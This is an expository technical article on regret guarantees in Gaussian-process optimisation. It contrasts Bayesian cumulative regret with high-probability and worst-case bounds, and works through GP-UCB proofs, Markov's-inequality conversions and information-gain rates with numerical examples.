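# Bayesian cumulative regret and high-probability regret guarantees in Gaussian-process optimisation

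## Regret, its sources of randomness and the guarantees built on it

Gaussian-process optimisation, also called Bayesian optimisation, is a family of methods for finding the maximum of an unknown function from a limited number of noisy trials. The function might give the strength of an alloy at each composition, or the accuracy of a machine-learning model at each setting of its training procedure. Every trial takes time or money, so the method chooses each one using a statistical model fitted to the earlier results. The model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, which gives a prediction for each untried point and a measure of that prediction's uncertainty.

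Theorists judge these methods by cumulative regret, the total value a run loses by not choosing the best point in every trial. Regret differs from run to run, so a theorem about it has to specify which runs it covers. A bound on Bayesian cumulative regret limits the average regret over functions drawn from the model. A high-probability bound limits the regret on all but a small fraction δ of runs. A worst-case bound applies to every function in some class. Two theorems with the same growth rate can therefore give quite different guarantees to someone optimising one particular function.

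*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) proved the first bounds showing that regret in this setting grows more slowly than the number of trials, and these bounds hold with high probability. Much of the later work bounded expected regret instead, and as late as 2026 some results had been proved for only one of the two kinds of bound.

### The model

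The objective f assigns a value f(x) to each point x of a domain, which may be a finite list of options or a region of d-dimensional space. In round t the algorithm picks a point x_t and observes

y_t = f(x_t) + ε_t,

where the noise ε_t comes independently each round from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². No gradients or other information about f are available. Srinivas and colleagues use temperature sensors in a building as their running example: the algorithm looks for the hottest spot by switching on one sensor per round, and every activation drains a battery.

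A trial at one point gives information about f at other points only if some assumption connects the values of f. The Gaussian-process (GP) prior connects them by assuming that the values of f at any finite set of points are jointly normal, with mean zero and with the covariance of f(x) and f(x′) given by a kernel k(x, x′). The kernel is usually scaled so that k(x, x) ≤ 1, and the theory assumes that the kernel and the noise variance are known.

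Three kernels recur. The linear kernel, the inner product of x and x′, makes f a linear function. The squared exponential kernel depends on the distance r between two points through

k(r) = exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)),

where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades; functions drawn with it are very smooth. The Matérn kernel adds a smoothness parameter ν:

k(r) = (2^(1−ν)/Γ(ν)) · (√(2ν)·r/ℓ)^ν · J_ν(√(2ν)·r/ℓ),

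with Γ the gamma function and J_ν the modified Bessel function of the second kind. At ν = 1/2 this reduces to exp(−r/ℓ), whose draws are jagged, and larger ν gives smoother draws.

After t trials the distribution of f given the data, the posterior, is again a Gaussian process. Its mean and variance at any point x are

μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + σ²I)⁻¹ y_t

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + σ²I)⁻¹ k_t(x).

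Here y_t (in these two formulas only) is the column of all t observations, k_t(x) is the column of covariances between x and the t points tried, K_t is the t × t matrix of covariances among those points, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the observations. The variance is the prior variance minus the part explained by the trials, and it depends on where the trials were made but not on the observed values.

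Suppose two points, a and b, each have prior variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8, the value a squared exponential kernel gives at a distance of about two-thirds of a length scale. The noise variance is 0.25, and one trial at a returns y = 1. The matrix K_1 + σ²I is then the single number 1.25.

- At a, the posterior mean is 1/1.25 = 0.8, a little under the reading because part of it may be noise. The variance falls from 1 to 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2.
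- At b, still untried, the mean rises from 0 to 0.8/1.25 = 0.64. The variance falls to 1 − 0.8²/1.25 = 0.488.

More trials at a reduce the variance at b, but never below 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The predicted value is better at a, but b has more room to turn out much better, and an algorithm must weigh these against each other. GP-UCB adds β_t^(1/2) posterior standard deviations to the mean at each point and picks the point with the highest total, where β_t is called the confidence parameter. Thompson sampling (GP-TS) draws a random function from the posterior and picks its maximiser.

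### Cumulative regret

Let x* be a point where f reaches its maximum. Round t costs the instantaneous regret r_t = f(x*) − f(x_t), and the cumulative regret after T rounds is

R_T = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T.

No term is negative. The algorithm never observes any of them, because that would require knowing f(x*).

An algorithm that settles on a point whose value is 0.1 below the maximum adds 0.1 to its regret in every round, so R_T grows in proportion to T. If instead R_T/T tends to zero, regret is sublinear, and the algorithm must come arbitrarily close to the optimum, because the smallest per-round regret cannot exceed the average. The best visited point therefore has a value within R_T/T of f(x*). If R_T ≤ 10√T, for example, the best visited value is within 1 of the maximum after 100 rounds, within 0.1 after 10,000 and within 0.01 after a million. Because of noise, the user cannot be sure which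 visited point is best, but picking one of the T points uniformly at random gives an expected gap of exactly R_T/T.

Cumulative regret also includes the losses from exploratory trials. Srinivas and colleagues point out that always sampling where the posterior variance is largest is a provably good way to learn the whole function but wasteful for optimising it, because the rule keeps sampling regions that could not plausibly contain a maximum. Low cumulative regret requires an algorithm to stop exploring such regions.

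### Where the randomness comes from

Takeno, Inatsu and Karasuyama (2024), in *Regret Analysis for Randomized Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound*, list the sources of randomness in R_T: the objective f, the noise, and any random choices the algorithm makes. They separate the objective and the noise, which come with the problem, from the algorithm's random choices, which the user produces. GP-UCB with a preset confidence parameter makes no random choices, so its regret depends only on f and the noise. Thompson sampling makes a random draw in every round.

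A simulation would treat the three sources of randomness as nested loops. The outer loop draws a function f from the prior, the middle loop draws a noise sequence ε, and the inner loop changes the random seed, which determines the algorithm's random choices ω. The result is an array of regrets R_T(f, ε, ω), and each guarantee in the literature summarises this array in its own way. Someone with a real problem faces only one f, and usually sees only one ε and one ω.

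Bayesian cumulative regret (BCR) averages the whole array:

BCR_T = E[R_T], with the expectation over f, ε and ω.

Fixed-function regret, E[R_T given f], fixes f and averages over the remaining randomness. Russo and Van Roy (2013) call this "regret" in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* and define Bayesian regret as its average over the prior, so "regret" in a paper may mean either fixed-function regret or R_T. Conditional expected regret, E[R_T given ω], fixes the algorithm's random choices and averages over the problem. It equals BCR when the algorithm makes no random choices.

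The high-probability bounds in the GP setting usually concern the joint distribution. Such a theorem gives a number B(T, δ) with

P(R_T ≤ B(T, δ)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability covers f, the noise and any random choices together. Some versions, including the main theorem of Srinivas and colleagues for finite domains, hold for all T at once: on a single event of probability 1 − δ the bound is never violated at any horizon. That is stronger than a separate statement for each T, where the set of bad runs may change with the horizon.

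Worst-case regret is the largest fixed-function regret over a stated class of functions. The class matters because the worst case over all functions is unbounded, and a GP prior puts some probability on functions with arbitrarily large values. The usual choice is the set of functions whose norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is below a set limit.

| Guarantee | Quantity bounded | Averaged over | Probability over | Held fixed |
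|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian cumulative regret | E[R_T] | f, noise, algorithm's choices | none | the prior |
| Fixed-function regret | E[R_T given f] | noise, algorithm's choices | none | f |
| Conditional expected regret | E[R_T given ω] | f, noise | the algorithm's choices, when the bound allows a failure probability | the algorithm's choices ω |
| Joint high-probability bound | R_T itself | nothing | f, noise, algorithm's choices | the prior and δ |
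| Worst-case regret | largest E[R_T given f] over a class | noise, algorithm's choices | none; in high-probability versions, noise and algorithm's choices | the class; the bound covers each f in it |

In the joint high-probability row, "with probability 95%, regret is at most B" means that the bound holds for at least 95% of pairs made of a function drawn from the prior and a run on that function. This row is the easiest to misread, because the statement can sound like a promise that 95 out of 100 runs on the user's own problem will meet the bound. If p(f) is the probability that the bound fails on a particular function f, the theorem guarantees only that the average of p(f) over the prior is at most 5%. The bound might fail on 5% of runs for every function, or it might fail on every run for one function in twenty and never for the rest. In the second case, a user whose function is among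 those that always fail gains nothing by repeating the experiment with fresh noise or a new random seed.

### A strategy that never explores

The guarantees can differ widely, as an example with a simpler prior shows. There are two arms (options) and 1,000 rounds. With prior probability 0.99, arm 1 is better than arm 2 by 1; otherwise arm 2 is better by 1. One strategy plays arm 1 in every round, regardless of the observations.

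The strategy's regret is 0 if arm 1 is the better arm and 1,000 if arm 2 is, so its BCR is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Its 99% high-probability bound is 0, which no algorithm can improve on, and the bound holds at all horizons at once. Its worst-case fixed-function regret is 1,000, the largest loss possible. Its conditional expected regret is 10, the same as its BCR, because the strategy makes no random choices. If the required confidence rises from 99% to 99.5%, the high-probability bound rises from 0 to 1,000.

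A strategy that tests could instead play each arm 20 times and then commit to the arm with the higher average. The tests add 20 to the regret whichever arm is better. If observations have normal noise with standard deviation 1, the difference between the two averages has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/20) ≈ 0.32, so the strategy commits to the wrong arm with probability about 0.0008. This adds about 0.75 to the expected regret over the remaining 960 rounds. The expected regret is therefore close to 20.8 on both functions, and so are the BCR and the worst-case expected regret.

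The strategy that never explores has a lower BCR than the tester (10 against 20.8) and a lower 99% bound (0 against 20), but a higher worst-case regret (1,000 against 20.8). The BCR ranking reverses at longer horizons because the regret of never exploring grows linearly, at 0.01 per round on average. At 10,000 rounds its BCR is 100, and the tester's is about 28. The non-explorer's 99% bound is still 0 and would be 0 after a billion rounds, so a bound at one fixed δ can be 0 while the average regret grows linearly.

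The gap between BCR and worst-case regret comes from the lopsided prior. Russo and Van Roy note that the two can differ much only if regret varies much between functions, and they give an example where it does not vary. The rewards are linear, the coefficient vector is uniformly distributed over the surface of a sphere, and the action set is the unit ball. By symmetry, Thompson sampling has the same expected regret for every coefficient vector, so its Bayesian regret equals its worst-case regret.

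A worst-case regret bound over a class of functions also bounds BCR under any prior confined to that class, because an average cannot exceed the maximum. This result does not apply directly to GP optimisation, because functions drawn from the GP do not in general belong to the RKHS class for which worst-case bounds exist.

### Markov's inequality

A bound on an average always yields some bound with high probability. For any random variable Z that is never negative, and any a > 0, Markov's inequality says that

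P(Z ≥ a) ≤ E[Z]/a.

Markov's inequality holds because a non-negative random variable Z is never less than a times the indicator of the event Z ≥ a, so taking expectations gives E[Z] ≥ a · P(Z ≥ a) for any a > 0. Regret analysis uses the case a = E[Z]/δ, which gives Z ≤ E[Z]/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. The same argument works for any non-negative increasing function φ with φ(a) > 0, giving P(Z ≥ a) ≤ E[φ(Z)]/φ(a). Taking φ(z) = z² gives the second-moment bound Z ≤ √(E[Z²]/δ), again with probability at least 1 − δ.

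Regret is never negative, so the inequality applies to it, and what it delivers depends on which quantity stands in for Z.

Setting Z = R_T turns a BCR bound into a joint high-probability bound at each horizon. In *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, Takeno and Iwazaki (2026) describe the standard high-probability bound for Thompson sampling as following from its BCR bound in this way. The high-probability bound is larger by a factor of 1/δ, which is 20 for 95% confidence and 1,000 for 99.9%.

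Russo and Van Roy apply Markov's inequality to fixed-function regret to show that a BCR bound carries over to most functions. Outside a set of functions with prior probability at most δ, the expected regret on each function is at most BCR_T/δ. This bounds the average regret over runs on a function, not the regret of a single run.

Take Z to be conditional expected regret. Its average over ω is BCR, so by Markov's inequality it stays below BCR_T/δ at any single horizon T for all but a fraction δ of the algorithm's random choices. Takeno and colleagues write that their BCR theorems guarantee nothing about conditional expected regret, which is too strong if taken literally. However, they want a bound that holds at all horizons and does not grow like 1/δ, and Markov's inequality provides neither property.

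Markov's inequality, applied to the failure probability p(f) on a particular function f, limits how unevenly failures can be spread across functions under a joint guarantee. If the average of p(f) is at most 0.05, then functions that fail on half or more of their runs have total prior probability at most 0.05/0.5 = 10%. Guaranteeing that at least 95% of functions, weighted by the prior, each succeed on at least 95% of runs requires a joint bound with δ = 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

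Markov's inequality cannot give a tighter bound without further information about Z. For example, the strategy that always plays arm 1 has BCR 10, so the inequality bounds the probability of a regret of 1,000 or more by 10/1,000 = 1%, which is exactly the probability that it occurs.

Going from a high-probability bound back to an average is harder, because the bound does not limit the regret on the runs where it fails. If the gap between the two arms were a million instead of 1, the 99% bound of the non-exploring strategy would still be 0, but its BCR would be ten million. Any proof in this direction has to control the regret on those excluded runs.

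### Maximum information gain

Most regret bounds for GP optimisation contain one number that measures how hard the kernel makes the problem. For a set A of trial points, the information gain is the mutual information between the observations y_A at those points and the function, I(y_A; f) = H(y_A) − H(y_A given f), where H is entropy. For Gaussian variables it has a closed form,

I(y_A; f) = ½ log det(I + σ⁻²K_A),

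with K_A the matrix of prior covariances among the points of A. The maximum information gain γ_T is the largest value this can take over all choices of T points.

The points a and b from before, with covariance 0.8 and noise variance 0.25, illustrate the information gain. One trial at a gives ½ ln 5 ≈ 0.80 nats. A second trial at a brings the total to ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.10, while a second trial at b brings it to about 1.35, so γ_2 is 1.35 for this pair. The total is the sum of the gains from each round. A trial at x_t adds ½ ln(1 + σ⁻²σ_{t−1}²(x_t)), which depends only on the posterior variance at x_t just before the trial.

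This split explains why γ_T appears in regret bounds. When the confidence bounds hold, an algorithm such as GP-UCB can incur large regret in a round only if it picks a point where the function value is still uncertain, and γ_T limits the total uncertainty across the T chosen points. The resulting regret bounds are of order √(Tγ_T), up to logarithmic factors, and are sublinear when γ_T grows slowly enough compared with T.

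How fast the gain rises depends on where the trials fall. Iwazaki (2025) shows in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* that T trials at a single point with prior variance 1 yield a gain of only ½ ln(1 + T/σ²). Srinivas and colleagues note that always sampling the point of largest posterior variance collects at least a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of γ_T. Finding the exact set of points that maximises the gain is NP-hard, but the theory needs only the growth rate of γ_T, which the table gives without constants for fixed dimension d and smoothness ν.

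| Kernel | Growth of γ_T | Order of √(Tγ_T) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | at most d log T | √(dT log T) |
| Squared exponential | (log T)^(d+1) / (log log T)^d | √T times powers of logarithms |
| Matérn with smoothness ν | T^(d/(2ν+d)) | T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)) |

The Matérn bounds of Srinivas and colleagues were equivalent to γ_T growing like T^(d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1))) up to logarithms. In two dimensions with ν = 5/2, that exponent is 0.55, compared with 0.29 for the rate in the table. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny argued in 2021 for the smaller exponent with a modest logarithmic factor, assuming that the kernel's Mercer eigenfunctions are uniformly bounded. Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, point out that nobody has verified this assumption for the Matérn or the squared exponential kernel, and that the work cited in its support treats the eigenfunctions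 of a different operator. Takeno and Iwazaki therefore used a slightly weaker Matérn bound with a larger power of log T. Janz and colleagues then proved matching upper and lower bounds for both kernels without the assumption, and these are the rates in the table.

Their upper bound rests on an approximation argument that also explains the exponents. Lay a grid of about M^d points over the unit cube. For a Matérn kernel, knowing f on the grid leaves a variance of order M^(−2ν) at any other point. The number of independent directions in which T trials can teach anything substantial, called the effective dimension, is then at most of order

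M^d + T·M^(−2ν),

where the first term counts the grid and the second collects what remains over T trials. Setting M = T^(1/(2ν+d)) makes both terms equal to T^(d/(2ν+d)), and for this kernel the information gain grows at the same rate. With the squared exponential kernel the leftover variance shrinks faster than exponentially in M. A grid with M of order log T/log log T is enough, and each of its M^d directions can contribute information of order log T, which together give the rate in the table.

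These rates are for large T, and in high dimension T may need to be very large before they apply. For the squared exponential kernel with d = 10, T = 1,000 and σ² = 1, the expression in the table, without its constant, exceeds two million. The determinant formula bounds γ_T by T/(2σ²), which is only 500 here.

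## GP-UCB: a high-probability bound and a bound on the average

GP-UCB is the simplest algorithm for comparing a high-probability bound with a bound on the average, because it makes no random choices of its own. In round t it computes an upper confidence bound for every point,

u_t(x) = μ_{t−1}(x) + β_t^(1/2) σ_{t−1}(x),

and picks the point where u_t is largest. Srinivas and colleagues include the uncertainty term because an algorithm that always picks the highest posterior mean tends to get stuck in a shallow local optimum.

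The size of β_t determines how strongly the rule favours exploration. In the earlier example with points a and b, after one reading of 1 at a, the upper bound is 0.8 + 0.447β^(1/2) at a and 0.64 + 0.699β^(1/2) at b, so GP-UCB returns to a if β is below about 0.41 and otherwise tries b. The theory prescribes much larger values. For two points in round 2, with a failure probability of 5%, β is 11.1 and GP-UCB tries b.

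### The theorem for a finite domain

Let the domain X be a list of |X| points, and choose a failure probability δ between 0 and 1. Srinivas and colleagues set

β_t = 2 log(|X| t² π² / (6δ))

and prove that

P(R_T ≤ √(C_1 T β_T γ_T) for all T ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − δ, with C_1 = 8/log(1 + σ⁻²).

The probability is over both the noise and the draw of f from the prior. *Parallelizing Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2012) breaks the argument into three parts: the confidence intervals contain f, their width at the chosen point limits the regret, and the widths shrink fast enough.

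The **confidence event** is that, in every round and at every point x, f(x) lies within β_t^(1/2) posterior standard deviations of the posterior mean. Fix a round t and a point x. Given the data from the first t − 1 rounds, f(x) is normal with mean μ_{t−1}(x) and standard deviation σ_{t−1}(x), because f came from the same prior that the model uses. A normal variable lies more than c standard deviations from its mean with probability at most e^(−c²/2). Taking c = β_t^(1/2), we see that f(x) lies more than β_t^(1/2) posterior standard deviations from the posterior mean with probability at most e^(−β_t/2). This bound still holds when the algorithm uses the data to choose its points, because it holds for each possible data set and therefore also on average over data sets.

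The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. Srinivas and colleagues apply this union bound to the |X| points in round t, which gives a failure probability of at most |X|e^(−β_t/2). Their choice of β_t makes this bound equal to 6δ/(π²t²). They then apply the union bound over rounds, and since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the bounds sum to exactly δ. The factor |X| inside the logarithm accounts for the union over points, and t² accounts for the union over rounds. With δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.03 in round 1 and 0.00000003 in round 1,000.

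**Regret in one round.** When the confidence event holds, the upper bound at the maximiser x* is at least f(x*). The algorithm picked x_t because no point has a higher upper bound. Hence

f(x*) ≤ u_t(x*) ≤ u_t(x_t) = μ_{t−1}(x_t) + β_t^(1/2) σ_{t−1}(x_t).

The lower end of the interval at x_t gives f(x_t) ≥ μ_{t−1}(x_t) − β_t^(1/2) σ_{t−1}(x_t). Subtracting,

r_t ≤ 2β_t^(1/2) σ_{t−1}(x_t).

This step uses the intervals at only two points, x* and x_t. The union over all of X is needed because x* depends on the unknown f and could be any point in X. The data determine x_t, so the interval there needs no union over points. *Regret-Based (ε,δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses this difference to tighten the per-round bound, with separate confidence parameters at x_t and near x* and one-sided intervals. For 100 points, round 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this idea reduces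 the factor in front of σ_{t−1}(x_t) from 13.2 to 12.5.

**Summing the rounds.** By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, R_T² is at most T times the sum of the squared regrets. Because β_t never decreases, that sum is at most 4β_T times the sum of the posterior variances σ_{t−1}²(x_t). Each of these variances lies between 0 and 1. On that range

s ≤ log(1 + σ⁻²s) / log(1 + σ⁻²),

because the right-hand side is concave in s and equals s at both ends. Round t contributes ½ log(1 + σ⁻²σ_{t−1}²(x_t)) to the information gain, and the total gain cannot exceed γ_T, so

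σ_0²(x_1) + … + σ_{T−1}²(x_T) ≤ 2γ_T / log(1 + σ⁻²).

Putting the pieces together gives R_T² ≤ C_1 T β_T γ_T for every T.

This bound uses γ_T, the largest information gain possible from any T points, although GP-UCB may choose less informative ones. Iwazaki gets a faster rate by bounding the information gain of the points GP-UCB actually selects.

### How large the bound is

Suppose there are 100 points, 1,000 rounds and noise variance 0.25, with γ_T = 10. Three unrelated points would allow an information gain of about 10, so the 100 points must be strongly correlated. At δ = 0.05, β_T is 43.8, so the interval extends 6.6 standard deviations on each side, and the regret bound is 1,476, or about 1.5 per round.

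If the 100 points were independent, γ_T would be 186 and the bound would be about 6,360. Playing one arbitrary point in every round has an average regret of about 2,500 on such a problem. The bound stays above that strategy's average regret until well after 10,000 rounds. The theorem establishes how regret grows, but the bound's numerical value may be useless at short horizons.

Part of the excess comes from the union bound, which adds up failures at neighbouring points as though they never coincided, although f takes nearly the same value at both. Srinivas and colleagues found in simulations that dividing β_t by 5 improved the results. They used 1,000 points in the unit interval, 1,000 rounds and δ = 0.1, so the prescribed β_t reaches 47 in the last round and the reduced one 9.4. At 9.4, the union bound over points gives a bound of 9 on the failure probability, which guarantees nothing because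 it exceeds 1, so their theorem does not cover the version of GP-UCB that performed best.

### The role of δ

The failure probability enters β_T only through an additive term:

β_T = 2 log(|X| T² π²/6) + 2 log(1/δ).

In the example with 100 points and 1,000 rounds, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises β_T from 43.8 to 53.0. The regret bound grows with the square root of β_T, so it rises by about 10%, from 1,476 to 1,624. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 10⁻¹² would raise it by only 46%. If the high-probability bound came from applying Markov's inequality to a bound on average regret, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 would multiply it by 100.

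The bound depends only mildly on δ, but the user must fix δ before the run. β_t depends on δ and determines which points the algorithm tries, so δ = 0.05 and δ = 0.0005 give two different algorithms. The 99.95% bound of 1,624 therefore does not apply to a run with δ = 0.05.

Widening the intervals only in the analysis does not help. Suppose the algorithm used c standard deviations and the analysis uses a larger number c′. The algorithm's upper bound at x* may then fall short of f(x*) by as much as (c′ − c)σ_{t−1}(x*), which adds to the regret. The proof bounds the sum of posterior standard deviations at the chosen points, but not the standard deviation at x*, which stays large if the algorithm has stopped sampling nearby.

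The same feature blocks the usual way of turning a high-probability bound into a bound on expected regret, which is to integrate over δ. Integrating requires one algorithm to satisfy the bound for every δ, but the theorem gives a separate algorithm for each δ and bounds its regret only at that probability level.

### Continuous domains

A union bound over the points of a region is infinite, so Srinivas and colleagues put a grid into the proof. They assume that X is a compact, convex subset of the cube [0, r]^d and that steep functions are rare under the prior: for some constants a and b and every coordinate j,

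P(the largest value of |∂f/∂x_j| over X exceeds L) ≤ a e^(−(L/b)²).

The condition holds for the squared exponential kernel and for Matérn kernels with ν > 2. It fails for the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, whose draws have no derivative. Srinivas and colleagues conjecture that no theorem of this form holds for that kernel.

In round t the grid has of order t² points along each axis. This is fine enough that f changes by at most 1/t² between any point of X and its nearest grid point, unless f is one of the rare steep functions. The algorithm never uses the grid and still maximises u_t over the whole region. The proof spends half of δ on the intervals at the chosen points x_t, a quarter on the intervals at the grid points and a quarter on steep functions. Let [x*]_t be the grid point nearest to x*. The chain of inequalities from the finite case then runs through [x*]_t and loses at most 1/t²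 on the way:

r_t ≤ 2β_t^(1/2) σ_{t−1}(x_t) + 1/t².

The losses add up to at most π²/6, which the theorem rounds up, giving R_T ≤ √(C_1 T β_T γ_T) + 2 for all T with probability at least 1 − δ. The confidence parameter is now

β_t = 2 log(2π²t²/(3δ)) + 2d log(t² d b r √(log(4da/δ))),

where the logarithm of the number of grid points has replaced log |X|. It grows like 4(d + 1) log t, so each additional dimension raises it. With d = 2, with r, a and b all equal to 1, and with δ = 0.05, β_t reaches 98.7 in round 1,000, or 9.9 standard deviations. Lowering δ to 0.0005 widens the regret bound by about 5%.

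### A crude bound on the average

In their simulations Srinivas and colleagues reported regret averaged over 30 functions drawn from the kernel, which estimates BCR and not the quantity that their theorem bounds. To bound BCR from the theorem, split the expectation according to whether the confidence event holds:

E[R_T] ≤ √(C_1 T β_T γ_T) + E[R_T on runs where the event fails].

If the high-probability bound fails, the regret is at most T·W, where W is the largest value of f minus its smallest. W has no upper limit under a GP prior, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, failed runs add at most T √δ √(E[W²]) to the average regret. Setting δ = T⁻² reduces this to √(E[W²]), which is at most 6.7 for 100 points with prior variance at most 1.

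With T = 1,000, δ is one in a million and β_T rises to 65.5. In the example with γ_T = 10, the bound on BCR is 1,804 + 7 = 1,811, which is higher than the 95% bound. The user must also know T in advance to set β_t.

A more careful estimate of the second term permits a larger δ. Mandl and Kekkonen (2026), in *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration*, study objectives that drift over time and bound the regret of failed rounds by the range of f. They use the fact that W has a tail like that of a normal variable. On any event of probability at most δ, they find, the expected contribution of W is at most

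δ (μ_w + 2σ_w √(2 log(e/δ))),

where μ_w is the mean of W and σ_w measures its spread. With δ = 1/T, the sum over T rounds then grows only like √(log T). For the example β_T is 51.7 and the bound on BCR is about 1,620.

### Bounding the excess in each round

Both versions of this conversion multiply the probability of failure by the whole range of f. But when an upper confidence bound fails, it usually fails by very little, since a normal variable that exceeds a high threshold of c standard deviations typically exceeds it by only about 1/c of a standard deviation. Russo and Van Roy's regret decomposition takes advantage of this. Write the regret in round t as

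r_t = [f(x*) − u_t(x*)] + [u_t(x*) − u_t(x_t)] + [u_t(x_t) − f(x_t)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because x_t maximises u_t. The other two brackets can each be averaged.

The bracket f(x*) − u_t(x*) is the excess of the maximum over its upper bound. Replace it by its positive part, and then by the sum of the positive parts of f(x) − u_t(x) over all points x, which can only be larger. Given the data, f(x) − u_t(x) is normal with mean −β_t^(1/2)σ_{t−1}(x) and standard deviation σ_{t−1}(x). The expected positive part of such a variable is at most

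σ_{t−1}(x) e^(−β_t/2) / √(2π).

Since σ_{t−1}(x) ≤ 1, the sum over X is at most |X| e^(−β_t/2)/√(2π). The choice

β_t = 2 log(|X| t² / √(2π))

makes this exactly 1/t², and the expected excess over all rounds together is at most π²/6 ≈ 1.64. (With only one or two points the formula is negative in round 1, so the domain needs at least three.)

Now consider u_t(x_t) − f(x_t). Given the data, x_t is fixed and the expected value of f(x_t) is μ_{t−1}(x_t). The expected value of the bracket is therefore β_t^(1/2)σ_{t−1}(x_t), one confidence width where the high-probability proof needed two. The posterior mean may be too high or too low at the chosen point, but its error averages to zero. Summing the rounds as before,

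BCR_T ≤ π²/6 + √(C T β_T γ_T), with C = 2/log(1 + σ⁻²).

C is a quarter of C_1, which halves the main term.

Overestimates and underestimates cancel across functions and noise sequences, but they may not cancel within a run. If the posterior mean is too high at a point, it may stay too high for many rounds while the algorithm keeps returning to that point. The bound on the average is lower partly because of cancellation across runs, which a bound for an individual run cannot rely on.

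*Bayesian Analysis of Combinatorial Gaussian Process Bandits* (Sandberg, Åkerblom and Haghir Chehreghani, 2023) proves a more general theorem for algorithms that choose up to K points per round. With K = 1, it has the same β_t and π²/6, but with 2(1 + σ²) in place of 2/log(1 + σ⁻²). The new constant is always at least as large, and at σ² = 0.25 it makes the main term about 1.4 times bigger. *Randomized Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound with Tighter Bayesian Regret Bounds* (Takeno, Inatsu and Karasuyama, 2023) states the result as a rate, BCR_T = O(√(T β_T γ_T)) with β_t growing like log t, for both finite and continuous domains.

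For a continuous domain, the grid argument works again without δ. If da ≥ 1, the steepness condition implies that the largest partial derivative of f has expected value at most b(√(log(da)) + √π/2). A grid with t² r d times this bound as its number of points per axis keeps the expected rounding error below 1/t². The constant π²/6 becomes π²/3, and the number of grid points replaces |X| in β_t.

The table collects the bounds for the running example: 100 points, 1,000 rounds, noise variance 0.25 and γ_T = 10.

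| Bound | β_t in round 1,000 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| High probability, δ = 0.05 | 43.8 | 1,476 |
| High probability, δ = 0.0005 | 53.0 | 1,624 |
| Average, crude conversion with δ = T⁻² | 65.5 | 1,811 |
| Average, crude conversion with δ = 1/T | 51.7 | about 1,620 |
| Average, excess in each round | 35.0 | 661 |

The exponent 2 in t² is convenient but not the best choice at this horizon. If β_t = 2 log(|X| t^p/√(2π)), the expected excess in round t is at most t^(−p). The sum of these bounds stays bounded for p > 1, grows like log T for p = 1 and grows like T^(1−p) for p < 1. Sandberg and colleagues find the same three cases for a version of GP-UCB that ranks points by a posterior quantile. Taking p = 1 in the example lowers β_T to 21.2 and the bound on BCR from 661 to 521. With p = 0 the parameter is constant and this argument gives only a linear bound. Expected regret can indeed grow linearly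 when the parameter is constant, as Takeno and colleagues (2024) show with an example.

### A confidence level chosen after the run

The schedule β_t = 2 log(|X| t²/√(2π)), from the bound on the average, contains no δ. It would match the schedule of Srinivas and colleagues only if δ were 4.1, but δ is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so their theorem does not apply to a run with this schedule. Markov's inequality does apply, but it turns the BCR bound of 661 into a bound of about 13,200 that holds with probability at least 95%.

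The decomposition allows a much better conversion, because only the excess needs Markov's inequality. The total excess over all rounds has expected value at most π²/6, so with probability at least 1 − δ/2 it is below π²/(3δ). At the chosen points, one-sided intervals with parameter η_t = 2 log(π²t²/(6δ)) hold in every round with probability at least 1 − δ/2. Combining the two,

R_T ≤ π²/(3δ) + (β_T^(1/2) + η_T^(1/2)) √(2Tγ_T / log(1 + σ⁻²))

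for all T, with probability at least 1 − δ over f and the noise. The algorithm never used δ, so the user can pick it after the run, as long as the choice does not depend on the data.

At δ = 0.05 this gives 66 + 1,315 = 1,381, slightly better than the 1,476 from the original theorem. At δ = 0.0005 it gives about 7,980, against 1,624 for an algorithm designed for that level. The factor 1/δ multiplies only a constant, so for any fixed δ that term becomes negligible as T grows, but for very small δ it dominates at moderate T.

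Mandl and Kekkonen draw the same distinction for drifting objectives. If the confidence level is fixed in advance, their bound depends on it through a logarithm. Choosing it afterwards multiplies the term for failed rounds by 1/δ. Because they keep the confidence parameter constant, that term grows in proportion to T.

### Where the proofs use the prior

Several steps of the proof don't depend on how f was generated. The inequality r_t ≤ 2β_t^(1/2)σ_{t−1}(x_t) follows by algebra once the confidence intervals are valid. The bound on the summed variances depends only on the kernel, the assumed noise variance and the chosen points, so it holds for any f.

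The proof of Srinivas and colleagues depends on the prior through the confidence event, whose failure probability e^(−β_t/2) comes from the posterior distribution of f(x). Small errors in the prior can change this probability by orders of magnitude. For example, if the model assumes a covariance of 0.8 between a and b but the true covariance is 0.5, then after very many trials at a, the model's standard deviation at b is 0.6, and an interval of 6.6 standard deviations extends about 4.0 on each side of the posterior mean. Under the model, f(b) falls outside this interval less than once in three billion draws, but the actual frequency is about once in 70,000. If f is fixed, there is no distribution over functions, and the guarantee for the intervals must come from the noise alone. Srinivas and colleagues prove such intervals for functions in the RKHS, with a much larger β_t that includes γ_t.

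On a continuous domain, the grid argument also relies on steep functions being unlikely under the prior. For a fixed f, a known bound on its slope would replace this use of the prior.

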